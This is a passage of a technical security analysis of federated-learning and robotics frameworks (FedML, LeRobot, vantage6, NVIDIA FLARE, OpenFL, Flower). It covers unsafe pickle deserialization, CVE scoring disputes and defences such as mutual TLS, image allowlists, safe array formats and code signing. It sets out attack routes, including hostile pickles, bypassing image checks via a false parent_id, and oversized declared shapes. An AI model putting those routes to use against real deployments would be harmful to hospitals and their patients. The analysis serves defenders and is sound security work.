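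### Trusting everyone who can reach the port

A developer who assumes that everyone able to reach the port is trusted may consider it acceptable to load pickles from anonymous senders. PyTorch openly makes this assumption for its distributed-training functions, which let several machines train one model together. PyTorch's *Security Policy* restricts these functions to "internal communication only". They omit authorization and encryption for speed. A machine that uses them accepts connections from any address and will "execute the workload sent without performing any checks". PyTorch warns that anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the program.

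PyTorch does not treat the loading of objects in PyTorch RPC as a vulnerability. A security advisory about it once carried a score of 9.8 but was withdrawn because it described "known functionality of PyTorch", according to Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory*. XGBoost, another machine-learning library, takes a similar position. Its *Security disclosure* tells users to make sure that nobody can tamper with the pickles its workers exchange.

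This is a defensible position for a company that trains a model on twenty machines in its own data centre. The people who can reach those machines' ports can usually log in or submit jobs to them already, so a malicious pickle would give them little extra access. Security checks also take time, and engineers notice small delays on a fast network. When Ziashahabi and colleagues compared communication methods on a local network, converting objects to and from bytes took up to 86% of gRPC's total delay. Training their largest model over gRPC was about nine times slower. Those figures don't measure the time spent on authentication or encryption, but they help explain why developers of cluster software remove as many steps as they can from sending and receiving messages.

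Suppose three hospitals connect their training machines over the internet. If the ports are open, "everyone who can reach the port" means everyone online. If the hospitals build a private network between their sites, an infected office computer at hospital A might still be able to reach the training machine at hospital B. If they admit only the three training machines, each hospital still lets the other two run code beside the patient records it had refused to share with them. In this last case, the assumption fails even without an outsider or a mistake in the network settings.

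Ziashahabi and colleagues, who include Chaoyang He of TensorOpera, reach a similar view of PyTorch RPC. It was the fastest method for most model sizes in their tests with machines on several continents, but they consider it and MPI unsuitable for untrusted wide-area networks. To run PyTorch RPC across Amazon's regions, they had to link the machines' private networks in pairs, which would be harder for competing banks than for one research team. For many real deployments they prefer a version of gRPC that sends large models through S3, and they cite gRPC's security features. FedML's vulnerable listener used gRPC with those features turned off.

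FedML's selling points may explain why software for separate organisations loads messages as if they all came from within one cluster. TensorOpera advertises that users can move a project from local development to real deployment "without code changes". Loading a pickle is harmless on a researcher's own computer, where every pickle comes from another of the researcher's programs, but the same line of code becomes dangerous when the sending program belongs to someone else.

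FedML also uses PyTorch's distributed training inside each organisation, to spread work over that organisation's own machines. This use fits PyTorch's policy if the internal network is closed. But FedML also lists PyTorch RPC as an option for the exchange between organisations, which does not fit the policy.

### The same design in a robotics library

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, had almost the same flaw, although it is unrelated to federated learning. The model that controls a robot may need more computing power than the robot has, so LeRobot can run the model in a program called PolicyServer while a RobotClient carries out the actions, as Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* explains. The two programs communicate over gRPC and may run on different machines.

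GCVE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) describes the vulnerability, CVE-2026-25874. Up to version 0.5.1, LeRobot's PolicyServer and RobotClient both called `pickle.loads()` on data from connections that had neither authentication nor TLS. An attacker could send the PolicyServer a pickle in place of the robot's observations or the instructions about which model to use. The RobotClient was vulnerable through the replies that carried its actions.

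The second route works against a machine with no open port, because the RobotClient starts the connection itself and then loads whatever comes back. An attacker could pose as the PolicyServer or, because there was no TLS, alter a genuine reply in transit.

LeRobot's developers knew about the flaw before the CVE appeared in April 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), a researcher using the name chenpinji reported it in December 2025. The project's technical lead, Steven Palma, replied in January that LeRobot had so far been "primarily a research and prototyping tool" and that deployment security had not been a strong focus. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck later found the flaw independently. Lobstein pointed out that the calls to pickle had `# nosec` comments next to them, which tell a security scanner to ignore a line. Hugging Face, which develops LeRobot, had created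 the safetensors format as a safer way to store models.

VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* said that Hugging Face planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July. Hugging Face's announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), does not mention the flaw, and GCVE's record, updated a week later, still lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version. This is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0, but an operator should confirm it in the code before opening the port.

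PyTorch's assumption fits LeRobot better than FedML, since one laboratory often owns both the robot and the computer that controls it. The two cases suggest that the design comes from ordinary habits in research software, where pickle handles any Python object, gRPC delivers it, and the first users all work in the same room.

### How arbitrary code execution scored 7.3

FedML's flaw nevertheless received much lower scores than LeRobot's. GCVE's *FedML-AI FedML gRPC server grpc_server.py sendMessage deserialization* (2026) lists scores of 7.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.9 under CVSS 4. Both come from VulDB, the vulnerability database that assigned the CVE. NVD finished analyzing the entry without adding a score.

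| Flaw | Privileges required | Confidentiality, integrity and availability impact | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedML, CVE-2026-5536 | none | all low | 7.3 |
| LeRobot, CVE-2026-25874 | none | all high | 9.8 |
| FLARE, CVE-2026-24186 | low | all high | 8.8 |

The first two vectors differ only in the three impact fields. CVSS 3.1 gives each field a weight of 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high and, for flaws with unchanged scope, combines them as

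$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times \left(1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right)$$

With all three at low, the result is 3.37. Adding the exploitability figure of 3.89 for an attacker without privileges gives 7.26, which rounds up to 7.3. With all three at high, the score is 9.8.

A "low" impact rating is hard to reconcile with Ana10gy's report. Under CVSS, "low" means the attacker gets only limited information or can make limited changes. Someone who runs arbitrary code in the FedML process can read every file the process can, change the model and stop the training. An operator might confine FedML so tightly that an attacker would gain little, but nothing in the record describes such a limit. VulDB marked its confidence in the report as "reasonable" rather than "confirmed", which may explain some caution, but CVSS has a separate field for confidence, so doubt about a report is not a reason to lower the impact.

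CISA's assessments differ in the same way, rating the technical impact as partial for FedML and total for LeRobot. Both ratings could be right only if FedML's loader gave an attacker less control than LeRobot's, and the published descriptions suggest no such difference.

A hospital that fixed flaws in order of score would put FLARE's 8.8 ahead of FedML's 7.3, although FLARE's attacker needs a certificate and FedML's only needs to be able to reach the port. It would do better to compare the vectors field by field, check who assigned them, and ask whether each impact rating matches the written description. It also shouldn't rank scores from the two CVSS versions together, because version 4 replaces the formula above with scores derived from experts' rankings of groups of flaws. FedML's flaw is "high" under version 3.1 and "medium" under version 4, so a rule requiring urgent action on everything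 rated high would apply to it only under version 3.1.

### No reply and no fix

Ana10gy submitted the report to VulDB on 18 March 2026. VulDB accepted it on 4 April, and the CVE entry appeared the next day. According to the CVE entry, someone contacted the vendor early and got no response, but the entry doesn't include the date or the channel. The message may have gone to an address that nobody at TensorOpera reads.

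No fix had appeared in the public records by late October. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting fedml package, versions [0,]* (2026) states that "there is no fixed version for fedml" and treats every release as vulnerable. GCVE lists ten releases, 0.8.0 to 0.8.9, but older ones may also be vulnerable. OpenCVE's *FedML-AI FedML gRPC server grpc_server.py sendMessage deserialization* (2026) advises users to "Patch Now" but also reports that the vendor has provided neither a fix nor a workaround.

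There is no known exploitation of the flaw. CISA recorded none on 6 April, and OpenCVE notes that the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, put it at 0.6% on 21 October, close to the median for all the flaws it covers. This is mildly reassuring, but an operator whose listener accepts anonymous messages may have little record of who sent them.

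### What each fix would stop

Operators can restrict access to the port with a firewall, require senders to authenticate, or change FedML to use a format that cannot call code. The table shows whether each measure alone prevents an attacker from running code through the listener.

| Attacker | Firewall that admits only members' addresses | Mutual TLS | Format that cannot call code |
|---|---|---|---|
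| A stranger elsewhere on the internet | stops | stops | stops |
| Another computer at hospital A that shares its public address | does not stop | stops, unless it has A's key | stops |
| Someone who can alter traffic between members | does not stop | stops | stops |
| Hospital A's own training machine | does not stop | does not stop | stops |

The firewall is the only one of the three that an operator can usually apply the same day without changing FedML. Each hospital should accept connections only from the federation server's address, and the server should accept them only from the hospitals' addresses. This prevents hospital A from connecting directly to hospital B, but A could still take over the server and attack B from there. Making FedML listen on a single interface would help less, because the other organisations must still be able to reach that interface.

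FedML needs to authenticate the sender before loading a message. Ordinary one-way TLS, which most websites use, would not do this because, as NVIDIA explains for FLARE, only the server has to prove its identity when a client connects. In FedML's gRPC exchange, the listener is the server, so a sender could verify that it had reached hospital B, but hospital B could not verify who sent the pickle it was about to load. Mutual TLS fixes this by requiring the sender to prove its identity too.

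An operator could add mutual TLS without waiting for TensorOpera by putting a proxy in front of FedML to check certificates. Since FedML listens on all interfaces, the operator would also have to block direct connections to its port, or an attacker could bypass the proxy. Neither measure would stop an enrolled participant or someone with a stolen key, as the FLARE case showed.

Only changing the format protects against hospital A itself. This requires new code at both ends, and that code must cover the whole message, including the model. Ziashahabi and colleagues, for instance, propose sending the round number and sender's ID in Protobuf and putting the model in S3 storage, from which the recipient fetches it to deserialize. If the stored model were a pickle, a hostile participant could still use it to run code.

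A safe format also doesn't verify who sent a message. If FedML adopted one without authenticating messages on its open port, a stranger could no longer run code through the loader but could still poison the shared model by sending false weights under hospital A's ID.

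## vantage6: senders who are already allowed to run code

The flaw in FedML let strangers run code on machines where they should have had no access. In vantage6, an open-source framework for analysing data held by several institutions, users are meant to send each other programs. For example, a researcher asks hospitals to run a program on their patient records, and each hospital sends back a result, such as a model's coefficients. Before version 4.0.0, vantage6 also used pickle by default to serialize these programs' inputs and outputs. How much that mattered depends on what the sender of each pickle was already allowed to do.

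### How a task reaches the data

Each institution in a vantage6 collaboration runs a node, which has access to the sensitive data. According to vantage6's project page, a central server keeps the accounts, tasks and results, and the researcher creates tasks with a separate program. (vantage6 calls that program a client, although it trains nothing and holds no patient data.) Health-RI, a Dutch organisation for sharing health data, describes the components of one deployment in *Application components for decentralised processing*. A task there goes through roughly these steps:

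1. The researcher logs in to the server and creates a task. It refers to a Docker image, which packages a program with the other software it needs, and it includes the program's input parameters.
2. The server splits the task into subtasks, one for each node.
3. Each node collects its subtask. The node makes the connection, so the hospital doesn't have to open a port to the outside.
4. The node checks its own configuration to see whether it may run the image, which it fetches from a registry.
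5. The node runs the program in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network, and connects it to a data source that the node's administrator has set up.
6. The program's output passes through the node to the server, where the researcher retrieves it.

*Making head and neck cancer clinical data Findable-Accessible-Interoperable-Reusable* describes a network in which any researcher with valid credentials could request a run, and the nodes then fetched the program automatically. The hospital makes its decision when it configures the node and does not have to approve each run.

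In *Multi-Cohort Federated Learning Shows Synergy in Mortality Prediction*, each node had to authorize the program images it ran. An earlier version, *MRI-based and metabolomics-based age scores act synergetically for mortality prediction* (2024), adds that the consortium's developers verified each program and recorded the SHA256 digest of its image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image.

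A program can create subtasks, and another program can combine the nodes' results before they reach the researcher. Health-RI notes that any vantage6 node can do this combining. Hospital B's node may therefore load data that hospital A's node produced.

### Which program loaded which pickle

The developers' advisory, republished as OSV's *Pickle serialization vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2023), states that vantage6 programs used pickles "to send aggregated data around and to pack algorithm input or output". They did so because the wrappers, ready-made code that handles an analysis's input and output, all used pickle by default. The flaw became public as CVE-2023-23930 in October 2023.

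| Data | Who could choose its contents | What loaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a task | the researcher | the program's container at each node |
| Partial result | the node that produced it | the container that combined the results, perhaps at another institution |
| Final result | the node that produced it | software on the researcher's computer, if the researcher opened it as a Python object |

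The last row is partly an inference. The advisory doesn't specify whether vantage6's own software unpacked final results automatically or researchers did it in their own code. But the wrapper had packed the output as a pickle, so a researcher would have had to load it somehow to use the coefficients. The central server only had to store and forward the pickles, though an intruder there might still have replaced one with another.

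As a workaround, the developers told users to specify JSON, a text format that can hold numbers, text, lists and named fields but has no instruction for calling a function. Like FLARE's restrictions on sending, this workaround would restrain only honest users if the recipient's wrapper still accepted pickle. The published records don't show whether a wrapper would have refused pickle.

According to Health-RI, the wrapper code that processes inputs and returns results comes from a template image, which developers extend with their own analysis. An old analysis would therefore keep its old wrapper until someone rebuilds its image, even if the hospital has upgraded its node. An operator applying the fix should check the images on the approved list as well as the version of vantage6.

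### Why the records give two fixed versions

According to the official description, version 4.0.0 contains the fix, but several databases list 4.0.0 and 4.0.1 as vulnerable and 4.0.2 as the first safe version. The change history in *CVE-2023-23930* (2023), a page on the vulnerability tracker CVEFeed, shows how the disagreement arose. When the entry appeared on 11 October, it listed "4.0.2 and prior" as affected and stated that no patch existed. Later that day, someone changed the text to "prior to 4.0.0" and added links to the patch and the 4.0.0 release notes. Two days later, NVD's analysts still set the limit at 4.0.2.

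The original text may have been out of date. The CVE number had been reserved since January 2023, and the developers' advisory still reads "Not yet" under the heading for patches. NVD does not explain its choice of 4.0.2. Other databases then repeated it. OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) gives 4.0.0 in its description but 4.0.2 in its list of affected versions, and attributes the second figure to NVD's product data. The number of databases that list 4.0.2 is therefore weak evidence for it.

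The default more likely changed in 4.0.0, given the correction and its link to the release notes. Operators do not need to rely on that, because a separate flaw in the image check, described below, makes 4.1.2 the lowest sensible version.

### What the pickle adds for each sender

A sender who is already allowed to run any code on a machine gains little from an unsafe serialization format. The format gives the sender more access only if a file can do more than the recipient has approved. In vantage6, this extra access ranges from almost nothing to complete control of another party's computer.

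If hospital B's node accepts any image, a malicious researcher can send a task whose program copies patient records into its output. Hiding the same instructions in a pickled input would achieve no more, since they would run in the same container with the same data, but it might help conceal the attack. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports that vantage6 gives data-centre operators control over the programs and access to their logs. An investigator who found a strange image in those logs could fetch and examine it, but a hostile input could leave only the name of a harmless image. Hospital B needs to restrict the images it runs, since switching to JSON would not protect it from a malicious image.

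Now suppose hospital B accepts only images that its staff have reviewed, including one that returns only the average age of a group of patients. The researcher may choose the group but not the program. With pickle, the researcher can send an input containing code that the staff never approved, which reads every record before the averaging begins. The node's check of the image digest would still pass, because the digest covers the image and not the input that arrives with each task.

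This gap is larger when the staff's review has tightly limited what a program can return, because an unsafe input format lets the researcher bypass those limits. A program that accepts any database query may already let the researcher extract the records with ordinary JSON input. Even an average age reveals a patient's exact age if the researcher can define a group containing only that patient.

A reviewed list also protects the data only if the node enforces it. NVD's *CVE-2023-47631* (2023) describes a flaw in which the node skipped its check on the image whenever a task had a `parent_id`, a field that presumably marks it as a subtask of another task. In the affected versions, an intruder or anyone else who controlled the central server could add a false `parent_id` and make the node run any program, even one not on the hospital's list. The developers fixed this in version 4.1.2.

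*Applying federated learning to combat food fraud in food supply chains*, which used vantage6 2.3.4, said that allowing only certain programs keeps data secure "even if the security of the server is compromised". That claim was too strong while pickle was the default, because an intruder who could replace a task's input could have used a hostile pickle to take over an approved program.

Nodes are not approved to run code on the machines that receive their results. If hospital A returns a pickle, its staff or an intruder on its node can run code on the machine that loads it, and all the access they gain there is new. If the recipient is a program at hospital B that combines the results, A's code runs inside B's container. If it is the researcher's computer, the code may get access to the researcher's credentials for the vantage6 server.

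With those credentials, hospital A could create tasks in the researcher's name at every hospital that accepts them. Even if all the hospitals restricted researchers to a list of reviewed programs, A could attach a pickled input to an approved program and reach the data at B and C, though it started with permission only to return a few numbers. This route is easy to overlook because people usually think of vantage6 as a way for hospitals to guard their data against researchers.

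### What containers confine

Containers reduce the damage that malicious code can do at the nodes. In the original design, each program ran in a network with no outside connection, according to *An Improved Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Patient Data* (2022), by Smits, van Beusekom and colleagues at the Dutch institutions behind vantage6. In Health-RI's deployment, a container can reach only data sources and services inside the institution's own installation, and the node removes the container when the task ends. Code from a pickle would therefore have difficulty reading the hospital's other files, downloading more tools or staying on the machine unless it exploited a flaw in the container system or a careless configuration.

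The container has to include the data, however. In vantage6's template for new programs, a function can receive the chosen database as a table already loaded in memory. Hostile code in the same container can read whatever the analysis can read, including columns the approved analysis never uses. It can also change the records if the connection permits writing. The mortality study also stored its models and performance measurements in the nodes' local database, so its programs presumably needed write access to at least part of it.

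A malicious researcher can take patient records even if the container has no internet access. The code can put the records in its output, which the node delivers to the server, where the researcher can collect them. Encrypting the output would make no difference if the researcher is the intended recipient. To prevent this, the hospital would have to inspect the output or limit its form, for instance by allowing only a few numbers of a known size.

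Version 3 also relaxed the isolation between institutions. Some methods of computing on encrypted data need frequent communication between nodes, so Smits and colleagues connected the containers through a virtual private network. By default, each container has one port that containers on other nodes can reach, and a program can request the addresses of the other containers in its task. An attacker's code in one hospital's container could use this connection to look for flaws in containers at other institutions. vantage6 also offers a proxy for selected internet addresses and a tunnel to external services. These are useful for some analyses, but hostile code can also use them to reach any address or service that an administrator has allowed.

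The isolation applies to programs at the nodes and does not protect the researcher. Researchers commonly use vantage6 from a notebook, an interactive document that runs Python code. Any code in a pickle loaded there would run with the researcher's permissions unless the researcher had set up a separate container.

### Two scores for one flaw

CIRCL's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023), from Luxembourg's incident-response centre, lists both severity scores with their vectors. GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, gave 5.5, and NVD gave 7.2. GitHub and NVD agree that the attacker needs high privileges and that the loss of confidentiality is high, but they disagree on the impact on integrity and availability.

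| Scorer | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Impact figure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | high | low | none | 4.22 | 5.5, medium |
| NVD | high | high | high | 5.87 | 7.2, high |

The exploitability score is 1.23 in both assessments. OSV's page for the CVE has GitHub's vector, and its copy of the developers' advisory has the same vector as NVD.

Neither scorer explains its choice. GitHub's figures would fit an attack on a node, where the code can read the attached data but the container limits what it can change or stop. NVD's figures are the usual ones for arbitrary code execution and would fit an attack on a researcher's unprotected computer. CISA rated the technical impact as partial in September 2024, which is closer to GitHub's figures, and recorded no exploitation.

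GitHub and NVD both rate the required privileges as high, which is harder to defend. A researcher with an ordinary account does not administer vantage6, although permission to run programs on hospital data is more than most accounts allow. If the required privileges were rated low, the score would be 7.1 with GitHub's impact ratings and 8.8 with NVD's. FIRST tells scorers to count only newly gained access. Under that rule, the flaw would score near zero for a researcher who may already run any program and much higher for a node that may only return results, so a single score cannot cover both.

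### Who may bring code to a FLARE site

FLARE also lets users submit training jobs that contain their own Python code, and treats this as a separate permission called BYOC ("bring your own code"). A hospital can therefore accept jobs built from components it has already installed and refuse those that contain new code. The same decision arises in Flower, which can deliver application code to its clients, but not at run time in a federation whose members agree on all the code and install it in advance.

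NVIDIA describes FLARE's approach as federated authorization, in which each organisation "defines and enforces its authorization policy" locally instead of following a central one. Hospital A can accept a researcher's custom code while hospital B refuses it, and the researcher can't override either decision. However, the policies grant rights to roles such as lead researcher, so a hospital also depends on whoever assigns those roles.

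A vantage6 node can use a reviewed list to restrict which programs run, whereas FLARE's permission lets a category of people run custom code. A hospital that grants this permission without reading each job is in the same position as a vantage6 node that accepts any image. It may also be giving the code more access, because FLARE does not require Docker. Unless the hospital has added its own isolation, custom code can run with the FLARE client's permissions, which may include access to other files on the machine.

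FLARE can also apply privacy filters, which modify results before they leave the site. NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* explains that in earlier versions only researchers could specify these filters. NVIDIA recognised that researchers may have little interest in protecting a hospital's data, and now lets the hospital's administrator set filters that apply to every job. A filter might catch patient records in the output of a badly written analysis. It offers less protection against hostile code, which may be able to interfere with the filter if both run in the same process.

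The severity of FLARE's own message flaws also depends on whether the sender was already allowed to run custom code. A researcher whose code a hospital already accepted would have gained little there by exploiting the unchecked type name in FOBS. But a client that only returns updates has no reason to be allowed to run code on the server, and the flaw let it do so.

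## OpenFL and Flower: sending arrays instead of objects

Federated averaging only requires clients to return numbers, so the file format doesn't need to store anything else. OpenFL and Flower, two open-source frameworks, both send model weights as named arrays. In OpenFL's standard design, participants agree on the training code and install it before training starts, whereas Flower's clients can download new code from the server for each run.

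OpenFL grew out of a collaboration between Intel and the University of Pennsylvania on training tumour-imaging models across hospitals. It illustrates the design well but is no longer a good choice for a new project. According to Flower's *OpenFL Migration Guide*, written with OpenFL's developers, nobody develops or maintains OpenFL any more. The latest release on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is version 1.9, and flaws found in it may never be fixed.

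### A round in OpenFL

OpenFL calls the server the aggregator and each client a collaborator. Before training, every participant installs a workspace, a folder that holds the training code, a list of required packages and a plan. The plan specifies which classes to use and their initial settings. OpenFL's *InfoSec Overview* then describes a round roughly as follows:

1. The client connects to the server's one open port over mutual TLS and sends a `GetTasksRequest`.
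2. The server reads the plan and replies with a `GetTasksResponse`, which contains metadata about the Python functions that the client should call.
3. The client runs those functions, which it already has in its workspace, on its local data.
4. If a task needs weights from the server, the client requests them with `GetAggregatedTensor`. (A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions.)
5. The client returns a `SendLocalTaskResults` message. It contains `NamedTensor` objects, which hold new weights or measurements such as the model's error.

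All these messages use Protobuf with fields fixed in advance. FedML also used Protobuf, but only to wrap a pickled object. OpenFL states that "No executable code is ever sent to the collaborator." Its clients also never open a port, so an outsider can't connect directly to a hospital's training machine the way they could with FedML's gRPC option.

The reply in step 2 still lets the server choose which functions a client runs. If the client accepts only functions the plan lists, a hostile server can choose only among code the hospital has approved. If the client accepted any name Python could find, OpenFL would have much the same flaw as FOBS, which does not check the type name. OpenFL's overview does not describe how the client limits the lookup, so a security reviewer should check this in the code.

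These steps belong to OpenFL's TaskRunner interface. OpenFL also has an experimental Workflow interface, which lets researchers write an experiment in Python, simulate it on one machine and then run it across the federation. The statement about executable code may not cover this interface.

### Trust moves to the workspace and the certificates

An attacker who can't send code during training can still try to get it into the workspace beforehand. Every client that installs the workspace will then run that code next to private data. Parvanov and Shah, who work on trust services and federated learning at Intel, write that data owners must review and agree to the code, which includes checking that the training script does not try to smuggle data out.

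This is a better time to check the files than the middle of a round, because people have time to read them and all the hospitals can read the same ones. The check is still hard. A malicious training script could encode patient records as numbers and hide them in the weights it returns, and the array format would not prevent this. The workspace also lists packages only by name, and few reviewers will read the source code of a package like PyTorch.

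A hospital also has to install the copy its staff reviewed. If they read one copy and the training machine downloads another from a shared folder, anyone who can write to that folder can bypass the review. The hospital could detect the substitution by comparing SHA256 digests, as the consortium in one vantage6 study did for its program images.

Participants must also trust the certificate authority. According to OpenFL's overview, the organisation hosting the aggregator usually runs the authority too, and verifies each identity before signing. One organisation therefore decides who belongs to the federation and combines everyone's updates. An intruder who took over the authority could issue certificates to invented hospitals. In a framework that loads pickles, each invented hospital could run code on the server. In OpenFL, they could obtain the shared model and send false weights, and four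 of them could outvote three real hospitals if the server combined updates by taking the median.

### Decoding one array

A recipient needs four things to rebuild an array: its name, its number type, its shape and its bytes. Take a small array with these values:

- name: `output.weight`
- number type: float32, little-endian
- shape: (2, 3), meaning two rows of three numbers
- data: 24 bytes

Float32 is a common format that stores each number in 4 bytes. "Little-endian" means the least significant byte comes first. The recipient cuts the data into six groups of 4 bytes, converts each group to a number and fills the rows from left to right.

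| Bytes | Number | Place in the array |
|---|---|---|
| 00 00 00 3F | 0.5 | row 1, column 1 |
| 00 00 80 BF | −1.0 | row 1, column 2 |
| 00 00 00 40 | 2.0 | row 1, column 3 |
| 00 00 80 3E | 0.25 | row 2, column 1 |
| 00 00 C0 3F | 1.5 | row 2, column 2 |
| 00 00 00 00 | 0.0 | row 2, column 3 |

To convert the fifth group, the recipient reverses it to 3F C0 00 00 and reads it as 32 bits. The first bit is the sign $s$, here 0. The next eight bits are the exponent $e$, here 127. The other 23 bits give a fraction $f$, here 0.5. The number is

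$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+f) = 1 \times 1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$$

(Zero is a special case, with all its bits at 0.)

This procedure never calls a function chosen by the sender. The sender does choose the name, but the recipient uses it only to find the matching layer in its own copy of the model. If a hostile client sent the name of an operating-system command, it would match no layer, and the recipient could reject the message.

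The description of the bytes must still be exact. In NumPy, an array's data type includes its byte order and the number of bytes per element. A recipient that assumed the opposite byte order would read 1.5 as about $7 \times 10^{-41}$. This mistake would ruin the model without causing an error, because the array is 24 bytes long in either byte order.

OpenFL's code follows the same pattern. OpenFL's *Function - model_proto_to_bytes_and_metadata* describes a routine that unpacks a model message into the bytes and metadata for each named tensor, along with a round number.

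### Checks a recipient needs

For an array with dimensions $d_1, \ldots, d_k$ and $b$ bytes per number, the data must have a length of exactly

$$b \times d_1 \times d_2 \times \cdots \times d_k$$

bytes. In the example this is $4 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$. The length is only one of the things to check.

| Check | A message that should fail |
|---|---|
| The names match those in the recipient's model, once each | one that contains `output.weight` twice |
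| The number type is on a short list | an array of Python objects |
| The shape matches the recipient's model | shape (3, 2), which also needs 24 bytes |
| The byte count matches the formula | 20 bytes for shape (2, 3) |
| The whole message is below a size limit | a thousand extra arrays |
| The values are finite | one that contains "not a number", a special float32 value |

The last check matters because an average that includes "not a number" is itself "not a number", whatever the other hospitals send.

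Participants in a federation can be strict about which updates they accept, since they know the model's layout before the round begins. The Google image network with 1,663,370 weights takes up about 6.7 megabytes in float32. A server training that network has no reason to accept a 500-megabyte update, or one with a layer that isn't in the model.

The recipient should apply the size limits before reserving memory. A sender can declare a shape of (1,000,000, 1,000,000) in a few bytes, but a float32 array of that shape would fill 4 terabytes. Software that reserved the space before counting the bytes could crash on a tiny message. Such a crash stops the training but does not give the sender access to the machine.

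Bugs in the decoder itself can be worse. For example, a decoder might multiply an array's dimensions using an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 4,294,967,295. For a shape of (65,536, 65,536), the product is one more than that, so the result wraps around to zero. The decoder would then reserve no space for the array and might write its data over other parts of memory, which an attacker can sometimes turn into code execution. Python's own integers do not wrap, but array libraries do much of their work in compiled code, where integers can wrap. Developers can fix such a bug without changing the format, whereas pickle calls functions by design.

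### How Flower encodes an array

*Source code for flwr.app.message.array*, from Flower's developer Flower Labs, defines an array with four fields: `dtype` for the number type, `shape`, `data` for the bytes, and `stype` for the method that produced those bytes. A separate record holds multiple arrays and their names. Flower's *Source code for flwr.app.message.arrayrecord* converts a PyTorch model's named weights into such a record one tensor at a time.

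Flower converts arrays to bytes using NumPy's file format. This format can include pickles, because a NumPy array can hold arbitrary Python objects as well as numbers, and NumPy stores those objects as pickles. Flower disables pickling both when it saves an array and when it loads one, and a comment at each place warns developers to "NEVER set allow_pickle to true". As with FOBS, only the restriction on loading protects a recipient. If a hostile client sends an array of pickled objects, NumPy raises an error without running the pickle.

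Flower also will not decode an array as NumPy data if `stype` is set to any other method. An application can still create an array with its own label and bytes and decode it with its own code. That code can use pickle, as it can with raw bytes in FLARE's messages.

Flower's code is less strict about size. A Flower array includes its number type and shape twice, once in the outer fields and once in the NumPy header at the start of `data`. The decoding method returns whatever NumPy reads from `data` without comparing it with the outer fields, so a hostile client could declare a shape of (2, 3) in those fields and put a far larger array in `data`. To check the shape, a recipient has to inspect the NumPy header or the decoded array. Because `data` includes the header, the formula for the byte count applies only to the bytes after it.

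A feature that saves bandwidth creates another weakness. Flower cuts long arrays into chunks and lists the order in which the recipient should join them. If several chunks are identical, as in an array of zeros, the list refers to the same one repeatedly. A hostile client could send a single 10-megabyte chunk and list it 10,000 times, and the recipient would try to build a 100-gigabyte array. The function that joins the chunks sets no limit on the total, though another part of Flower may. The function also makes a second copy of the joined bytes at the end, so even an array from an honest client briefly needs twice its size in memory.

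### How application code reaches Flower's clients

Flower splits each client into two programs. The long-running SuperNode handles communication and starts a short-lived ClientApp, which contains the code for one project. Flower splits the server the same way, into a SuperLink for communication and a ServerApp for the project's code.

When a researcher starts a run from the command line, the code travels in a Flower App Bundle. According to Flower's description of its network connections, a SuperNode fetches the bundle from the SuperLink when it joins a new run, and the ClientApp process then executes it. The weights travel separately. Replying to ddosantos in the forum thread *Initial model distribution on deployed Flower architecture*, a Flower developer said that the bundle generally holds only code and that the ServerApp supplies the initial weights.

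Flower's array messages can therefore be safe even though the same server sends programs to every hospital. Anyone allowed to submit a run can already execute code at the hospitals without a pickle flaw, as can a vantage6 researcher whose image a node accepts. The array encoding protects hospitals against participants who aren't allowed to submit code, and the server against clients that only return updates.

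The risk then depends largely on who can submit a run. The SuperLink can require users to log in through an outside identity service, but this is optional. In recent versions, the interface that accepts runs shares a port with the one that SuperNodes use to fetch work and return updates, so a firewall that admits hospital A's SuperNode to that port also gives it access to the interface that accepts runs. If login isn't required, hospital A could presumably submit its own run, and its code would reach hospitals B and C.

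An operator can also limit which clients may join. Flower's *Changelog* (2025) describes a command that adds a SuperNode's public key to the server's list of accepted clients. This list does not restrict the code that those clients receive.

Flower introduced signatures for the code in May 2026. Flower (2026) gives the example of 100 hospitals training a medical imaging model. If every hospital reviews each app, they do the same work 100 times, and security is only as good as the most careless review. If one central authority reviews the apps, every hospital has to trust it. Flower instead lets anyone review an app on Flower Hub, its site for sharing apps, and lets each hospital decide whose reviews it accepts.

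Flower's *Sign Hub Apps* explains how a reviewer signs an app. The reviewer runs a command that downloads the bundle and unpacks it for inspection, then types SIGN and supplies a private key. The signature covers the bundle's digest and a timestamp, so it does not match an altered bundle. A hospital can start its SuperNode with a list of trusted reviewers' public keys, and the SuperNode will block any app that none of them has signed.

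This gives Flower something close to the agreement that OpenFL's participants reach before training, with several gaps:

- The list is optional. As Flower's *SUPERNODE_INVALID_TRUSTED_ENTITIES* explains, a SuperNode without one runs with no such verification.
- The signature proves that someone with the key approved the bundle. It cannot prove that they read it.
- A bundle names the packages it needs but does not contain them. Flower leaves automatic installation of these packages off for SuperNodes. A hospital that turns it on may run code that no reviewer of the app has seen.
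- For at least one kind of app, Flower Hub builds the bundle again on its own server from the developer's files. Reviewers should inspect that bundle, because the developer's copy may differ from it.

In May 2026, Flower still described signing as a preview feature. This matters for hospitals that leave OpenFL, because they move from code they installed themselves to code that can arrive with each run. Flower published its migration guide in November 2025, before it announced signing, so a hospital that moved early may have no list of trusted reviewers.

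### What attestation adds in OpenFL

Reviewing a workspace shows participants what code they agreed to run. Hospital A still can't see what code hospital B's machine or the server is actually running, and their certificates only confirm their identities.

OpenFL can close this gap with a trusted execution environment, the kind of isolating hardware behind FLARE's confidential computing. Intel's version, SGX, keeps the program in protected memory called an enclave, which even the operating system cannot read. Parvanov and Shah describe how a participant proves what is inside:

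1. When the OpenFL program starts, the processor's quoting service produces a signed "quote", which contains measurements of the software and hardware.
2. The program sends the quote to Intel's attestation service.
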